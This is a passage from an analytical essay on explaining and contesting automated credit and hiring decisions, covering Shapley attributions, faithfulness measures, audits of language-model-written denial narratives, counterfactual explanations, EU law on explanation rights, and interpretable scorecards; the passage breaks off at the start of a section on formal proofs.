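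| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected | In the notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | No |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | No |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

The notice lists the delinquency and the inquiries but not utilization. Correcting utilization alone would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Correcting both listed factors would remove 5.5 of the total gap of 9.5, while correcting utilization and the delinquency would remove 7. If the bureau had misreported her utilization, she would have no reason to check the entry that raised her log-odds most.

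Shanklin and colleagues show why ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not work as a general rule. Suppose a model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score if either the credit history or the utilization is adverse. If both are adverse, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking would rate both factors at zero and might omit the cause of the refusal.

The Shapley shares are 2 and 2 in this case as well, so an applicant who can fix either problem and an applicant who must fix both have identical shares, though they need opposite advice. The shares divide responsibility for the denial, but the law does not settle whether "principal reasons" means the factors with the most responsibility or the ones most worth correcting. A lender could defend either reading. An auditor can demand that the lender state which reading it uses and rerun the model with one factor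 corrected at a time to check whether the notice omits a large interaction.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

An auditor may not be able to avoid this argument by measuring how faithful each explanation is, because the result can depend on the measure. Researchers have proposed many measures, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three of the best known can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

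If an explanation gives an input 3 points, resetting that input to a baseline value should lower the score by 3. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when every input outside the explanation is reset. A small fall means that the inputs in the explanation are enough to support the result. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when only the inputs in the explanation are reset, and a large fall means that the result depended on those inputs.

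The proof uses an invented model with four inputs and a score of 20. Resetting the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations, A, B and C, each attribute the score to the inputs differently and name the two inputs they rank highest.

| Explanation | Points given to inputs 1 to 4 | Inputs named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
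|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of changing any one input, so it has the best infidelity. But it has the worst sufficiency, because inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. B has the best sufficiency because inputs 2 and 3 alone produce a score of 7. C has the best comprehensiveness because resetting inputs 3 and 4 lowers the score to 1. These measures conflict because the inputs interact, so the effect of changing one depends on which others change with it.

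One invented model shows that such reversals are possible, not that they are common in lending. But it is enough to show that auditors can't treat faithfulness as a single quantity. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures differ because an explanation doesn't specify which claim it makes about the model. A letter that names utilization could mean that utilization was enough to cause the refusal, that the refusal would not have happened without it, or that it contributed more than other factors did. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

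Shanklin and colleagues conclude that once the purpose of an explanation determines what it claims, an auditor can test that claim. This seems right, and it is milder than some skeptics' conclusion that the measures are too unreliable to use. But the lender may decide what the explanation claims after seeing the results. A lender can also report whichever of several respectable measures its notices do best on, so the auditor should choose the measure before testing begins.

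### Explanations written by language models

Shapley shares are signed decimals, which few applicants can interpret, so lenders and software firms have begun to consider using a language model to turn them into readable prose. Two audits from 2026 tested whether the prose matches the numbers. Both used public datasets, so neither examined letters that a lender had sent.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a complete system of this kind. They trained a combination of five models on 32,581 loan applications and explained its scores with two methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley shares relative to a sample of applicants instead of one reference. LIME fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of the complex one near the applicant. They averaged the results and gave a language model with 2.7 billion parameters the four strongest factors, with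 their directions, and the applicant's profile. They instructed it to write two or three sentences without jargon or numbers, and they removed randomness from its output.

One narrative concerned a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% chance of default, which the narrative attributed to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and the venture. An auditor could check the direction of these four claims against the numbers. Only the claim about renting was right, because age, income and the purpose of the loan had all lowered the estimated risk. The narrative also left out the size of the loan, which had the largest effect, nearly three times that of the next factor.

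The text reads well, and its errors follow common beliefs about credit. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model relied on its prior expectations (for instance, that venture lending is speculative) instead of the numbers. They note that a single case cannot establish an error rate. The case does show that careful instructions and a fixed output do not guarantee accuracy, since a system without randomness repeats the same mistake.

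Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) provide the missing rates in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, one on credit, one on employment and two on education. Five language models wrote narratives explaining each prediction from its top three SHAP factors. Another model extracted the claims from each narrative, and the researchers compared them with the original numbers. They also checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

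The credit data came from German loan applications of the 1970s. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct for those cases.

| Language model | Applicant's values | Direction of effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

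In 86% of the errors of direction across the four datasets, the narrative presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, having no checking account often counted, counterintuitively, in an applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly. An applicant who believed the narrative might open an account and worsen her score.

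The more expensive models made far fewer of these mistakes, and neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the error rates don't show the best that current models can do. Price still matters, though. Pratama and Tseng chose their small model because a lender pays for every narrative it generates and could run the model on ordinary hardware.

The errors also fell unevenly between men and women. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the most important factor whether or not it was. It was the most important factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model identified the top factor correctly for 90% of the men and 65% of the women. Hiding the applicant's sex from a language model does not reliably prevent this kind of disparity, because it arises from a financial detail that differs between the groups. The two most accurate models showed no significant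 differences in faithfulness between groups.

A lender can catch many of these errors automatically. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks: that every factor in the narrative was among those supplied, that each has the right direction, and that the narrative includes the strongest one. If a narrative fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. These checks would have blocked the faulty narrative in Pratama and Tseng's own audit. They are close to a formal check of a small part of the problem, because the numbers give a precise specification for the narrative. However, software must first identify the claims in the narrative.

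However, the numbers may be unreliable. In Pratama and Tseng's system, eight inputs appeared in both SHAP's and LIME's top ten, but in a different order, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. The language model received an averaged ranking that matched neither method's, so a narrative based on it could pass all three checks and still misdescribe the scoring model.

### What an accurate reason establishes

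Suppose Dana's lender avoids all these problems. It picks a sensible reference, declares its measure of faithfulness in advance and writes "one missed payment on your credit report". The reason is faithful but still unsound, because another woman missed the payment. The notice helps Dana recognize the error because she knows the missed payment isn't hers, but the lender's model doesn't contain that information.

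She could lose even that help if the model used a summary of her history. Pratama and Tseng's dataset included an internal loan grade, which they say was based partly on past defaults. Their system relied heavily on the grade and hardly at all on the separate record of defaults, which ranked 16th of 17 inputs. A notice that cited only the grade would accurately describe the model's decision but give an applicant like Dana no reason to look for a stranger's missed payment. To find that error, an auditor would have to trace how the lender calculated the grade.

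A factor named in a denial can be true and relevant but still be given the wrong weight, and the lender does not have to disclose the weight it used. An auditor can get the weight from the lender, but needs evidence of how similar borrowers repaid to judge whether it was right.

The reasons given for a credit decision can be accurate even when the score is not, as with Pratama and Tseng's system. It ranked applicants well. Given one who defaulted and one who repaid, it assigned the higher risk to the defaulter about 95% of the time. But its probabilities differed from the observed default rates by about 12 percentage points on average, more than twice the limit the researchers had set. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the estimated probability by nearly 8 points on average. Dana missed her lender's approval cutoff by 4 points, so with a model that unstable, a trivial change in her file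 could have reversed the decision. Even a perfectly faithful notice would not include this.

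## Counterfactual explanations and the right to contest a decision

Dana can learn from her adverse action notice what counted against her, but not what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation provides this, for example "if you had used less of your credit limit, we would have approved the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularized the method in 2017, defined the counterfactual as the nearest input that changes the decision. If x is the applicant's recorded data and d̂ is the lender's decision rule, the counterfactual is the x′ that minimizes the distance ‖x − x′‖ among all inputs for which d̂(x′) ≠ d̂(x). Much of the software in use returns a close input without searching for the closest.

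The method takes little computation, works on any model and doesn't require the lender to reveal how its model works. But the answer depends on how the lender measures distance. Dana's log-odds of repaying are 1.82, and she needs more than 2.197, which corresponds to the lender's threshold of a 0.90 probability. One fewer missed payment would add 0.77. Suppose that using one percentage point less of her credit limit would add 0.03, and each extra $1,000 of income would add 0.02. To measure distance, the lender considers one change at a time and divides its size by the typical spread of that input among applicants.

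| Change that would reverse the refusal | New estimate | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment fewer | 0.93 | 0.5 payments | 2.00 |
| Credit use 13 percentage points lower | Just over 0.90 | 25 points | 0.52 |
| Income $19,000 higher | Just over 0.90 | $30,000 | 0.63 |

Lower credit use is the nearest change, so the lender tells Dana that she would have got the loan if she had used 13 percentage points less of her limit. This is true of the model, but it gives her no reason to look for another woman's missed payment in her file. If missed payments had a spread of 2 instead of 0.5, their distance would be 0.50 and the lender would cite them in the explanation.

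### Recourse and contestability

People can use a counterfactual for recourse or to contest a decision. Recourse takes the decision as correct and identifies what a person can change to get a different one. Contestability is the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Dana's explanation is good advice for recourse, because she can pay down her cards and apply again, but she would then be making up for a stranger's missed payment. To contest the refusal, she needs the change that the lender ranked last.

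Recourse and contestation often call for different facts, as Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. An applicant can't change her race, so race is useless for recourse, but proof that a white applicant with the same file would have succeeded is a strong ground for a complaint. In one of their examples, an employer rejects a man named Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, which is the nearest counterfactual because it is the smallest change that would have been enough. He would also have got it if he were white, and Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on that fact even though it isn't the nearest counterfactual.

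An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose has a motive to mention only the candidate's experience and leave out protected traits such as race or sex. Disclosing everything relevant requires many tests, because protected traits can matter in combination. A model might still reject a candidate if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Even if each trait has only one alternative value, k traits give 2^k − 1 combinations to test, or 1,023 for ten traits.

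### True reasons that give useless advice

Recourse can fail even when the stated reason is correct. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested language models that explain decisions made under exact rules, such as those for food assistance, student aid and access to software. In one case, a family applying for US public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which bars admission. A small language model correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

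Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. When several rules each require a refusal, the explanation must include at least one changeable fact from every rule. A single correct reason is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons had no single reason that was enough.

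The study covered 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. When a denied application had broken several rules, the five strongest models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, while the smallest models (8 to 21 billion parameters) did so 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons for denial, the average for the strongest models fell to 84%. Checking whether the stated reasons were true scored 0.49 at telling useful explanations from useless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A strong language model scored 0.97 when Arunkumar asked it whether acting on the explanation would work.

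These percentages don't estimate how often real applicants get useless advice, because the cases were drawn evenly from all possible combinations of facts. The rules were also exact, while a credit model adds up many small effects. But the same failure can happen with a score, as with the applicant in the previous section who had to fix both her credit history and her utilization. A counterfactual computed from the decision rule avoids this failure because, by definition, it changes the result. This supports Arunkumar's recommendation to build explanations from the rule. In the experiments, three small models that received every reason from the rules gave recourse-valid explanations 95% of the time on average.

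### The European rights

European law links explanations to the right to contest a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where the GDPR permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The court rejected the argument that the bureau only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the court relied on the German judges' account that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse credit.

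In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what a person must be told about an automated decision. According to Malta's data protection authority, IDPC, an Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

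The judgment entitles her to an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The word "actually" means the account must be faithful to how her data was used. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, as *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains.

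The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026, is easier to invoke. A borrower only has to show that the assessment of her creditworthiness involved automated processing of personal data, not that software made the decision alone. Article 18 entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). She may also express her point of view. The same article requires lenders to use "relevant and accurate information", which would help a borrower with Dana's problem.

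Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so Górski concludes that credit applicants must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Article 86 therefore matters most to job applicants.

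The starting date of the Article 86 right is less certain. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, its 2026 amendment, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a rejected applicant could argue that her right already applies. An employer could answer that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In the United States, Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions, is due to take effect in January 2027.

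None of the European provisions mentions counterfactuals, though companies may find them an attractive way to comply. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, read Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, stable, short and specific to the case. Judging from the literature rather than from measurements, they gave DiCE, a widely used counterfactual method, the top mark for citing only changes that matter and the bottom mark for stability, because its results can change from one run to the next. If Dana asked twice and received two different explanations, she could reasonably wonder what other explanations the lender could have given her.

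### Errors somewhere near the applicant

Explanations are supposed to help people contest decisions by revealing conflicts with common sense. If a lender refuses Dana and approves someone almost identical, one of the two decisions looks wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if the common-sense rule behind this judgment is correct, the conflict doesn't establish that the refusal was wrong.

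The example has one input, x, which is between 0 and 1 and equals a person's true chance of repaying. The lender should approve anyone whose chance is above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong, estimating the chance as 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. An applicant at 0.20 asks for a counterfactual and learns that someone just above 0.25 would get the loan.

| | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Correct decision on the evidence |
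|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Neighbour | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant is right that the two cases deserve the same decision, but that decision is a refusal. The model's mistake was approving the neighbouring case. Showing that the model makes an error on a case similar to hers doesn't entitle her to the loan, since most models make such errors.

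The same holds for two other common kinds of explanation. LIME's linear approximation can show that the model's estimate moves in the wrong direction. For someone at 0.60 in the example, the estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance rises. The model still correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model gives nearly everyone nearby the same decision. In the example, any x above 0.25 and up to 0.75 guarantees approval. This conflicts with the sound rule that anyone below 0.5 should be refused, but an approved applicant at 0.55 still received the right decision.

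Freiesleben and colleagues also found such a conflict in the German credit data. Their model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Most people would find that absurd, and it shows a defect in the model. However, the researchers had deliberately overfit the model by letting it grow without limit. It was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone in the same data would have been right about 70% of the time. The case illustrates the conflict but doesn't show that it is common among lenders.

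The argument is sound, but it sets a high standard of proof. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A neighbour's unexplained approval seems enough for a review. The argument also covers only mistakes about the facts. If a counterfactual shows that an applicant would have succeeded had she been white, she can object to the use of race whether or not the model correctly estimated her chance of repaying.

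### Three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: equally good models that give conflicting decisions, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model left out.

#### Conflicting models

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give the same person different results. This is called predictive multiplicity. If the evidence supports these models equally, a lender can't easily defend a refusal that depends on which one it happened to train.

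Suppose Dana's lender trains its model 100 times, and 60 versions refuse her while 40 approve her. At least 40% of the versions are wrong about her, since 40 are wrong if she should be refused and 60 are wrong if she should be approved. In general, if a is the share of models that approve someone, the chance that a model chosen at random from them is wrong about that person is at least the smaller of a and 1 − a.

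This isn't enough to overturn the refusal, because the bound never exceeds one half and doesn't identify which models are wrong. An even split shows that the result was arbitrary, which is a serious complaint, but it doesn't show that Dana should have got the loan.

The bound is also weak when her case looks strongest. If 95 of the 100 models approve her and the lender happens to use one of the other five, the bound is only 5%. She could fairly ask why the lender prefers its model to the 95, but all the models learned from the same data and may share a mistake. For the same reason, agreement among them proves little. All 100 might refuse her because the stranger's missed payment was entered in her record, a possibility that the theorem excludes by assuming accurate inputs.

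Conflicting models are therefore a good reason to review a decision but, on their own, a weak reason to reverse it. The lender also has to sample the models randomly and without regard to Dana's data, or it could pick ones that agree. Small samples understate the conflict. If the true split is even and the lender trains only two models, they agree half the time, so the estimated bound averages 25% instead of 50%.

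#### Wrong data

Dana has much better evidence if she can prove that the missed payment isn't hers. With the record corrected, the lender's model gives her 0.93, above the lender's threshold. This argument assumes that the model is right, but a lender that denied this would be questioning the tool it uses for every other applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see the data used about them and run the model on corrected values.

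To contest a decision, a person first needs to see the data behind it. In a similar case described by Huang and Grote, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debt relative to her income. Asking her to check the file would always expose the mistake, while a counterfactual would do so only if it happened to mention that ratio.

#### Facts the model left out

Accurate data can still omit a decisive fact. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. A doctor who learns of the diagnosis has a good reason to set the prediction aside.

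Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of challenge with a theorem that, if the probabilities are exact, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But their proof works only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose each applicant in a group has a 92% chance of repaying, and Dana's lender, with its threshold of 0.90, approves them all. It is wrong about the 8% who default. A new fact splits the group in half, with chances of 89% and 95%. The lender now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and 47% of its decisions are wrong.

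More evidence still benefits the lender. If every loan has the same potential gain and loss as Dana's, the lender's expected profit rises from $100 to $125 per applicant, because a default costs it nine times what a repaid loan earns. But more evidence can also lead the lender to refuse more people who would have repaid.

The lender also has no model for calculating how much a new fact, such as Yaojun's diagnosis or a borrower's signed job offer, should change the estimate. The person contesting the decision has to persuade someone, and the two sides may end up negotiating.

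Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence, through the rights to an explanation and to express a point of view. They admit that providing this access would be costly and could expose trade secrets, but reply that a company unable to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. The case for access to personal data is the strongest, since the GDPR's preamble already calls for companies to correct inaccuracies. It is harder to read the GDPR as requiring a lender to train and disclose rival models.

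### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote want to repair counterfactuals instead of abandoning them. They would let the applicant query the model several times and choose which changes to test, so the company would no longer decide which counterfactual she sees. Dana could ask what her score would be without the missed payment. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access for correcting data, so the two papers differ less on the remedy than on what counts as enough evidence.

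The applicant still has to know what to ask. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen candidates for low-skill service jobs. A query could confirm that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness lowered the result and that it had little bearing on the work, which reports from his earlier jobs could support. But he might not have realized that his illness was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people a case worker who knows the law, the field and the model.

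This would make counterfactuals take much more work to provide. Companies would also have to limit the number of queries, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People who understand the model can game it, and those with more money and education can do so more easily. Even so, allowing a few queries and providing some expert help seems reasonable when a refusal deprives someone of a home or a job.

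### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. He distinguishes how a decision-maker reached a conclusion from the grounds that support it. A judge must set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to the ruling. Describing the judge's brain activity isn't required, and simply reporting an expert witness's conclusion isn't enough. Górski wants a bank that relies on a credit score to likewise provide the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and a chain of argument that the applicant can dispute.

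A justification of this kind would help Dana more than the advice to use less of her credit limit. If the lender wrote that she had missed a payment, that missed payments predict default and that its policy therefore required a refusal, she could deny missing the payment and ask for evidence that missed payments predict default.

But a justification can be unfaithful to the real reasons for a decision. A lender whose model had marked Dana down for her postcode could still defend the refusal with a respectable argument about her debts. Judges can do this too, and Górski notes that intuition and personal bias may affect a ruling that the judge then justifies from legal sources. He suggests that language models, supported by a layer of expert rules, could eventually write the justifications, which would make persuasive ones even easier to produce. To find out whether the debts mattered, an auditor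 would have to change the debts and the postcode separately in Dana's file and see which change reversed the refusal.

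## Models and rules simple enough to check directly

An auditor can skip that experiment if the lender's model is short enough to read. A scorecard gives points for a few facts and converts the total into a probability, so the addition that produces the decision is also a record of how it was made. Suppose Dana's lender replaces its scoring model with a four-line scorecard.

| Line | Points if true | Dana's file | Dana's points |
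|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed payment in the past two years | −2 | True | −2 |
| Uses more than half of her credit limit | −1 | False | 0 |
| Income of $40,000 or more | +1 | True | +1 |
| Oldest account open for at least five years | +1 | True | +1 |
| Total | | | 0 |

The lender converts the total into a chance of repaying with p = 1/(1 + e^(−(total + 2))).

| Total | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
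|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Dana's total of 0 gives her an 88% chance of repaying, below the lender's 90% threshold, so the lender refuses her. Without the missed payment, her total would be 2 and the lender would approve her.

The card's four true-or-false lines allow only 16 kinds of applicant, so an auditor can list them all. The card approves four of them, none with a missed payment. The other lines add at most 2 points, which is too few to offset a missed payment and still reach the total of 1 needed for approval. Dana would learn from an adverse action notice that the missed payment counted against her, but not that it ruled her out whatever else was in her file. An auditor can also see from the card how much weight each fact gets, but not whether that weight is right.

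An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input and adds their heights: log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_m(x_m). A reader can inspect the curves one at a time. A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

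A program called CORELS found this list by minimizing

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Anyone can see that the resulting list uses age and sex, and can object to that.

### The argument for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants organizations to use models like these for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Her main objection is that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation as the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether her own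 decision is one of those.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn a similar idea into a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They add up the effects that an explanation reports for each input and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's output on new data. If the inputs are statistically independent, even the best sum cannot capture interactions between them. In the earlier model, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. If each applies to half the applicants, independently, the best sum of separate effects reproduces only two-thirds of the variation in the model's output.

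An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong causes. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model that represents their effects incorrectly can give weight to race even if COMPAS does not.

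Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with 4% of forms that have four entries, though an error on a short form does more damage, as Dana's does. A readable model also makes it easier to account for facts it leaves out. A loan officer who learns that the missed payment belongs to another woman can cross out the −2. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

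### What they cost in accuracy

Lenders would still resist a scorecard that let through many more bad loans. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable, particularly when the data already come in meaningful columns, such as income and debt. The rule list above was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won a prize.

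Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect this. A dataset of limited size often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. Having so many possible models makes a single refusal look arbitrary, but it is also a reason to look for a readable model. Rudin offers this as a conjecture, and finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert time.

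*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend mainly on interactions among many inputs, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

Lending data from 2026 partly supports both sides. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. The readable model, a logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does. It had an AUC of 0.734, compared with 0.792 for a neural network. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The neural network therefore ranked about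 six more of every hundred such pairs correctly.

That is a real disadvantage, but it isn't decisive. Logistic regression normally gives each input a single weight, and an additive model, which can fit a curve to each input, might have done better. AUC also doesn't depend on the lender's approval threshold, so it doesn't show how many approved loans would default.

Another weakness of the logistic regression was its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, which was 0.162 (lower is better). If the test cases had the same 15.2% default rate, giving every applicant a 15.2% chance of default would have scored 0.129. The model ranked applicants usefully, but a lender that compares probabilities with a threshold, as Dana's does, would have to recalibrate it first.

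Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. On Alcarva's figures, the lender could keep its neural network under that law. The milder one would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are. It seems to suit lending better, because a regulator could then see the six pairs in a hundred and consider whether they justify using a model that nobody can read.

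### Readable and still unfair

Alcarva's logistic regression did not use sensitive attributes, but it approved members of a marginalized group, defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position, at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants (the disparate-impact ratio). Among creditworthy applicants, its approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalized group.

Ordinary inputs can produce such a gap. The last line of Dana's scorecard gives no point to anyone who moved to the country three years ago, though it never mentions origin. An auditor who can read the card can find that line and measure its effect, but this doesn't settle whether the lender may use it. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, points out in a discussion paper on fairness that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, and that deciding whether it is takes a judgment about norms and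 context.

The neural network was more accurate but treated the groups less equally, with a ratio of 0.58. Alcarva then tried adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model during training if a second model can guess an applicant's group from its output. This raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, better than the plain logistic regression on both measures. A member of the group might reasonably prefer the debiased model to the logistic regression, even though she could read only the latter.

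### What one explanation reveals about a complex model

A lender that keeps a complex model can still explain its decisions one at a time. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that such explanations may reveal nothing about how the model treats other applicants.

This definition of an informative explanation starts with the set of all models the auditor considers possible. Learning Dana's score lets the auditor discard every model that gives Dana a different one. Seeing the explanation lets the auditor also discard every model for which it would be false. The explanation is informative if, for some sample of other applicants, it rules out a pattern of scores that was possible before the auditor saw it.

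A decision tree, for example, sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions, and a tree that asks each applicant at most K questions has at most 2^K outcomes. If the auditor knows that K is 2, there are at most four outcomes. Dana's refusal accounts for one, and the tree could still give any scores to three other applicants. A counterfactual explanation rules out some of these possibilities by revealing a second outcome, which leaves only two free.

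If K has no limit, the tree can fit any number of other applicants, whether or not it must also fit the counterfactual. A complicated enough tree could approve Dana if her credit use were 13 percentage points lower, as her lender told her, but refuse her if it were 14 points lower.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP on trees of unlimited depth, for gradients (the slope of the score at the applicant's position) on differentiable functions, and for anchors that hold only most of the time. Collecting more explanations doesn't help if their number is finite. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative, because everyone closer to Dana must get the same decision as she did, but practical software rarely provides that guarantee.

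These theorems support the broader conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if the model is simple. Being additive is not enough to make a model simple. SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model exactly at the applicant's own values, but the explanation is uninformative if the curves can jump arbitrarily often. The person receiving the explanation also needs to know some limit on the model's complexity, such as the depth of a tree or how fast the score can change.

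The results concern what an auditor can rule out with certainty, and a trained lending model may behave far better than the worst model the auditor has to consider. They also matter less to Dana than to a regulator, because one rerun can settle Dana's question about the missed payment. A regulator who reads a thousand denial letters to learn how a lender treats applicants in general may draw conclusions that the letters cannot support.

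### Properties that a computer can prove

A regulator can get general conclusions from a proof instead. Take the requirement that higher income never lowers a score. If f is the scoring model, then for any two applicants x and x′ who are identical except for income,

income(x′) ≥ income(x) implies f(x′) ≥ f(x).

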